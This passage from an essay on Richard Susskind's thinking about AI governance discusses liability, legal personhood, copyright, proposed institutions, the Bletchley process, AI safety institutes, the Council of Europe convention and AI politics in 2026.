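A liability rule would let the car choose its speed but make the company pay for any injuries. If an accident has probability *p* and would cost *H*, the company should allow the extra speed only when the benefit is greater than *p × H*. The rule would permit the emergency journey, since saving a life is worth a small added risk to others. But the company could also let its cars speed routinely and treat the compensation as a business expense.

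The rule fails when a company cannot pay for the harm it does. Suppose a developer worth £5 billion releases a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected harm is £100 million, but the developer can lose no more than its £5 billion, so its expected loss is only £5 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the danger warrants on prevention. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, but compensation is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to receive it.

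### Legal personality and intellectual property

Under the liability rule, a court must be able to find a person or company to hold responsible. Morrison reports that Susskind considers legal personality (the ability to hold legal rights and duties, as people and companies do), intellectual property and the court system unfit for a future with advanced AI. In his notes, Susskind recommends *The Line*, a book on AI and personhood by the legal scholar James Boyle.

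Legal personhood fits a self-driving car badly. If the car were a legal person, an injured pedestrian could sue it, but it would have only the money someone had given it, so a manufacturer could avoid paying damages by giving it almost none. A court would also have to decide whether a program that drives a million cars is one person or a million, and whether it is still the same person after an update. Companies raise fewer of these problems because they have assets, and directors whom a court can punish.

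If the law refuses AI systems this status, someone has to trace every harm to a human being or a company. That is simple enough for a car with one manufacturer, but it would be much harder for a program that had worked unsupervised for months, using tools from a dozen suppliers. A legislature could require an insurance fund for each such system without calling the system a person. This would also avoid arguing about whether machines deserve rights for their own sake, which doesn't need to be settled to compensate pedestrians.

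Intellectual property law has a similar gap because it assumes a human creator. In The Breaker's *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, the interviewee is surprised that American courts simply held that "inventor" means a natural person, and expects bad results because patents are meant to reward companies for inventing things and publishing how they work. If an AI system invents a drug and nobody qualifies as the inventor, the company may keep the method secret or name an employee who did very little.

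Copyright law has to deal with both the material an AI system learns from and the work it produces. Britain's 1988 copyright act gave the rights in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it. That worked for a program with one operator, but with a modern image generator, the user types a sentence, a company trains the model, and thousands of artists supply the pictures it learns from, usually without being asked. Susskind cites John Perry Barlow's 1994 essay "The Economy of Ideas", which argued that digital copying would undermine rules designed for physical books and records.

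### The complaint that he gives no answers

Gibb complains that Susskind does not say where to draw the regulatory line on copyright. When her review came out in March 2025, British artists and publishers were campaigning against unregulated AI. The government had proposed in December 2024 to let developers train on published work unless its owner opted out, while many artists wanted developers to ask first and pay. Susskind says he last visited his online sources in the autumn of 2024, so he had probably finished most of the book before the proposal appeared. He could still have considered concrete options such as those of the legal scholar Nkem Itanyi, whose proposals to shorten copyright terms and require watermarks on AI-generated media are described in the UNESCO paper.

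Susskind's defence is that he was writing a different kind of book. He told the American Arbitration Association that he wanted to put technical detail aside and get everyone discussing the effects of AI, and he warned against being "too dogmatic in any way". LLRX describes his aim as replacing vague impressions with clear mental models, and the Legal Talk Network says he hopes to provoke a global discussion of the ethical and legal implications. Rozenberg, in *Real, not artificial*, says the book is for general readers who want to know whether to be alarmed or enthused, and these readers have little need for a draft copyright bill. Cross adds that if the public avoids the difficult questions, technologists will answer them instead.

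Mlčáková's complaint is almost the opposite of Gibb's. She thinks Susskind presents too many of his own opinions, although she grants that he also sets out the alternatives. Both reviewers have a point, because Susskind is outspoken about how people should reason and how urgently they should act, but says little about what the rules should be.

That is acceptable in an introduction for general readers, but it is a weakness in a book that calls for emphatic action through law within about a decade. Susskind has shown elsewhere that he can be specific. SCL records that he helped write the Civil Justice Council's 2015 proposal for online dispute resolution, which won support from senior judges and government funding. He also insisted on pilots before the work went too far.

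A worked example on copyright would also have tested Susskind's method. An outcome-thinker would spend little time on whether a machine "reads" a novel as a person does, and would ask how each rule would affect writers' incomes and the supply of new books. Those are better questions for a minister to start with. But the minister would still have to decide how much income writers should lose for the sake of cheaper and more capable AI, and Susskind offers no way to settle that.

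## Building institutions and keeping the public involved

Susskind says more about who should help decide political questions, such as how much income writers should lose to AI, than about how to decide them. He thinks politicians and the public leave too much of the debate to the people who build AI.

### Technologists and everyone else

Susskind told the ABA Journal that technology is too important to leave to the technologists alone. One reason is that the heads of AI companies stand to gain from what they predict. In a passage quoted in Morrison's review of *How to Think About AI*, he calls them "too vested" to speak reliably about AI's future effects. He also complains that they "pronounce too dogmatically" on ethics, social impact, international relations and regulation. He told Marr that technologists may be wonderful at technology, but their experience of making law and policy "is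 likely to be minimal".

Inexperience and financial interest need different remedies. A government can make up for an engineer's ignorance of law by also consulting lawyers. But lawyers and economists have no way to check what a company says about a model it has not released. The government needs its own technical staff, with access to the model, to check those claims.

Susskind's own talks show how hard it is to avoid relying on AI companies' claims. At Axiom's London event in June 2026, he said that leading AI developers put AGI 20 to 40 years away in 2022, and that many now say five to ten. He also cited Anthropic's statement that AI had written nearly all the code in recent versions of its model Claude. Both claims come from people he considers too vested to be objective. They may well be right, since a company's engineers see results long before anyone else, but a forecast of AGI within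 five years also helps a company raise money.

Susskind told Marr that he wants "an army of our very best" economists, sociologists, lawyers, business people and policymakers instead of a debate run by technologists. He compared the task to the Apollo mission. The comparison conveys the scale of the effort, but President Kennedy gave Apollo a single goal, landing a man on the Moon before the end of the 1960s, and the public could see on television whether NASA had met it. Susskind's experts would first have to agree on a goal. Economists can estimate how many jobs a policy would eliminate, but their training does not equip them to decide how many job losses a country should accept.

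Ordinary people have as much right as experts to answer that question. According to Gibb, Susskind asks governments, institutions and businesses to be vigilant, and he wants people to "shout loudly" for the continued future of humanity. That is a small role for the public. In the review that Naughton quotes, Abbate complains that Susskind "leaves little room for human agency" and seriously considers only one form of human oversight, regulation, about which he is ambivalent. She has a point, because public debate changes little unless somebody has to act on its result.

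To take an example that is not Susskind's, Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to review its constitutional ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over several months, then voted on recommendations. Parliament considered these and held a referendum in 2018, in which voters repealed the ban. A government could use the same method to ask which decisions people want humans to keep making.

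Neil Rose's *Susskind* (2026), an article for the news site Legal Futures, quotes from the new edition of *The Future of Law*, which Susskind first published in 1996. Susskind expects that by the early 2030s most AI systems will need no human supervision, and that keeping "a human in the loop" will more often make results worse. If he is right, people will have little say over individual decisions, and the public's best chance for control will come earlier, when a country chooses which decisions to hand over to AI. Susskind suggests that criminal law might be an exception because society may consider human involvement "intrinsically important" there, a judgment that no test of accuracy could settle.

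He also wants lawyers to lead the conversation about AI governance, since they draft laws and advise organisations at the highest level. The choice is odd given his research on nine professions with his son Daniel, an economist. He told Axiom's audience that only the clergy adopted new technology more slowly than lawyers. Lawyers also have a financial stake in AI. According to Rose, Susskind thinks many elite firms privately see it as a way to increase profits under their old business model. Lawyers should be included because they know how to write rules that a court can apply, but that skill is a weak reason to put them in charge.

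Susskind's remedy for slow adoption is for everyone to use AI daily. He praised a general counsel, the head of a company's legal department, who told the whole team to spend half an hour a day on it for six months. He dislikes relying on a pilot group because everyone else keeps their strong opinions about a technology they have never used. Members of Parliament who will vote on AI laws could follow the same advice, though using a chatbot daily would teach them about today's systems and might strengthen the technological myopia he warns against.

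### A national institute for English law

Susskind proposed a National Institute for Legal Innovation to strengthen English law and legal services. The Critic describes this as a call for "a UK institute for AI", which could be mistaken for a laboratory that tests dangerous systems. In *The courts should be beacons in upholding the rule of law*, Susskind (2021) said he had suggested the idea in The Times in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. He was concerned about a growing backlog of serious criminal cases and a civil process that most citizens could not use. He asked leaders of the legal profession to plan beyond their own terms of office.

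Susskind called again for a new UK institute at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, on 6 July 2023. He spoke as a director of LegalUK, a group that the Lord Chief Justice set up in 2017 to promote English law to international business. By then AI had become a main part of the argument. According to Legal IT Insider's *Susskind calls for new UK institute to innovate*, he complained that lawyers had responded to AI with events, blogs and lectures but "little that is authoritative". His models for the institute were the Alan Turing Institute, which works on data science and AI, and the Francis Crick Institute, which does biomedical research.

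Legal Futures' *LegalUK calls for creation of National Institute for Legal Innovation* lists seven aims for the proposed institute. It would promote Britain as a centre for resolving disputes with the help of technology, improve access to justice, follow new legal technology, train young lawyers, build prototypes, do research and make the courts sustainable. None of these aims concerns the safety of AI systems. Susskind objected that "the loudest voices" treated AI as a problem instead of an opportunity. He was worried about inaction, which he later included in his list of risks.

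He supported the proposal by pointing to foreign competition. The Global Legal Post's *Susskind calls for UK body to meet AI’s legal challenges* explains that China planned to have an AI system supporting its civil law by 2025 and also had Hong Kong, whose common law resembles England's. The European Commission wanted to lead the world in regulating AI. Susskind therefore treated China and the EU as Britain's rivals for legal business, although the international law he now wants would need their cooperation.

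It was also unclear who would pay. The Law Society of Scotland's *Susskind seeks National Institute for Legal Innovation* (2023) describes a body for the government to establish, while The Global Legal Post describes an appeal to lawyers and businesses to invest. Susskind told Legal IT Insider that the institute would be independent, supported but not led by the government, and that he was still collecting views on how best to design it.

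No such institute seems to have opened. The nearest official body is the *English Law Promotion Panel*, which advises ministers on promoting English law abroad. It first met on 8 December 2025, according to the government's notice, *Deputy Prime Minister convenes legal and business leaders*. Its members include Susskind and Dame Elizabeth Gloster, the chair of LegalUK, whom Legal Futures' *Lammy launches English Law Promotion Panel* also names. At its third meeting, on 2 July, members were still discussing which business sectors to approach and what to tell them (English Law Promotion Panel minutes, 2026).

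Promotion was only one of LegalUK's seven aims, and the panel has no laboratory or research staff. Another government scheme, the AI Growth Labs, comes closer to the aim of building prototypes. Society for Computers and Law's *UK government unveils new AI initiatives for the legal sector* (2026) says the labs will advise developers on how existing rules apply to their products, beginning with legal services. Together, the panel and the labs cover part of what Susskind wanted for lawyers, but neither would help a minister find out whether a new model was dangerous.

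### The Commonwealth post

In July 2024 the Commonwealth's Secretary-General, Patricia Scotland, made Susskind her Special Envoy for Justice and AI. His remit was to use AI rather than to govern it. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Secretary-General appoints Prof Richard Susskind Special Envoy for Justice and AI* (2024) describes the job as helping the 56 member countries provide equal access to justice for everyone by 2030, one of the United Nations' development goals. For example, a chatbot that explained to tenants how to challenge an eviction would have been within his remit.

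Susskind told Axiom's audience that he took the post because the Commonwealth, with 2.6 billion people in countries such as India, Canada and Australia, might be able to exert coordinated international influence. He finds regulation slow and too national for a global problem.

The Commonwealth can't make binding law for its members, and neither the United States nor China belongs to it. But it can write model laws, as it did for computer crime in 2002, and many members share enough legal tradition to adopt one with few changes. Its mandate on AI was also broader than the envoy's. In November 2022 law ministers had asked Commonwealth staff to study how member states were using AI in the justice sector and to consider drafting common principles, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat.

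The main public result of Susskind's appointment seems to be his keynote speech at the Secretariat in March 2025, before the panel discussion with Lord Neuberger. In it, he said more had happened in AI in the last four years than in the previous 40. Scotland left office about a week later, and Axiom's account refers to his time as envoy in the past tense. A speech is a small result for a goal that covers 56 countries, although an envoy depends on staff and money that others control.

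### Bletchley and the safety institutes

According to Gibb, Susskind wants both national and international law within his ten-year window. At Axiom's event, he said the closest comparison to AI was nuclear technology, because the internet and smartphones brought risks but not existential ones.

His timetable is ambitious compared with the history of nuclear control. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bomb, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, twenty-five years after the bomb. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job in one respect. They can weigh uranium and seal containers, but anyone who obtains an AI model's parameters can copy them in minutes. Large collections of AI chips are easier to find than copied parameters, so an agreement could start with the chips.

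In the notes to his book, Susskind cites two international texts. One is the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The governments recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, by accident or through misuse. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies in light of what they learned.

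None of this is legally binding, so a country that did nothing after Bletchley faced no penalty. The declaration was still worth having because American and Chinese officials signed the same description of the danger and the governments promised to meet again.

The meetings have continued, but with less emphasis on catastrophe. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and India named its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The most useful product of Bletchley may be the International AI Safety Report, which gives ministers advice that no AI company controls. In it, scientists from many countries, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assess the evidence on what advanced AI can do.

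The British and American governments also announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. These are public bodies whose engineers test advanced models, for instance by checking how much help a model gives with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They address Susskind's complaint about vested interests, since their staff can examine a company's model without having a financial stake in the company. But the British institute began with no legal power to demand access to models, so it depended on companies to provide it voluntarily.

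Both governments have since renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it now focuses more on crime and national security and does not cover bias or free speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A body that concentrates on security can still test for the catastrophic risks on Susskind's list, but somebody else has to study job losses and over-reliance, which seem likely to affect far more people in the next few years.

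### The Council of Europe convention

The other text in Susskind's notes is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty about protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. As a framework convention, it sets general obligations and leaves the detail to states or later agreements.

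A country that ratifies the convention must make sure that its public authorities, and companies working for them, respect principles such as equality, privacy and accountability when they use AI. It must also assess the risks of AI systems, consider whether to ban some uses, and give people a way to complain if a system seriously affects their rights. The country must address the risks created by other private companies too, but it may choose whether to apply the convention's principles to them or take other measures.

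Article 19 comes close to Susskind's call for a wide debate. It requires each country to try to ensure public discussion of the important questions about AI, with attention to its social, economic and ethical effects. A government could satisfy this with an online consultation that few people notice or with something like the Irish assembly.

The convention does much less about the dangers that frighten Susskind most. It excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to work that protects their national security, so it would not restrain a government building AI weapons. It also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet in use.

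Britain, the United States, the EU and Israel were among those that signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. Signatories must carry out the convention's duties only after they ratify it and it comes into force. To come into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. It was still not in force at the end of 2025.

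### The attention of 2026

Susskind told Axiom's audience in June 2026 that three dangers were getting too little attention: the loss of white-collar jobs, disinformation that distorts democracy, and AI weapons. Politicians began to take AI seriously over the following months, though nothing suggests that this was because of him.

In early September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament. It would prohibit developing superintelligent systems, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Timandra Harkness's column in UnHerd (2026). A bill like this rarely becomes law unless the government supports it, but it brought one of Susskind's six possible futures before Parliament. In arguing for it, Sobel said the heads of AI companies put the chance that the technology ends all human life at between 10 and 25 per cent.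 Campaigners against the companies thus rely on the companies' leaders for their most alarming numbers, as Susskind does for his dates.

Harkness thinks a ban would be futile and wants governments to protect critical infrastructure instead. She points out that a fire at a single electricity substation closed Heathrow Airport. Stronger power grids would be useful in any of Susskind's futures, including the one in which the AI bubble bursts, so they are an easy first step. But they would do nothing about an engineered epidemic or mass unemployment.

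Parliament had already begun to hear from people outside the companies. For *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American academics, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville.

In the United States, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just machines that surpass people, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

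Outside auditors could partly address Susskind's worry about vested interests. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace one who is too strict. American investors learned this in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditors had approved misleading accounts, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect audit firms. The accord's minimum standards for companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, will be more useful if someone other than the companies checks the auditors' work.

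Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that AI decided few races but that strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature.

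This is the wide public debate Susskind asked for, and it covers at least one of the dangers he called neglected in June, the loss of jobs. It also concentrates on harms that voters can already see. Worried parents have good reason to want a law on children's chatbots now, but such a law does little to prepare a country for AGI.

Attention has therefore come faster than preparation. In the new edition of *The Future of Law*, published as these events unfolded, Susskind still describes people as "comprehensively ill-prepared" for AGI. Of the 2026 measures, Sobel's bill deals most directly with systems beyond human ability, but it is only a proposal. The White House accord has firm dates but no legal force. The new Congress, which takes over in January 2027, could make some of the accord's promises compulsory.
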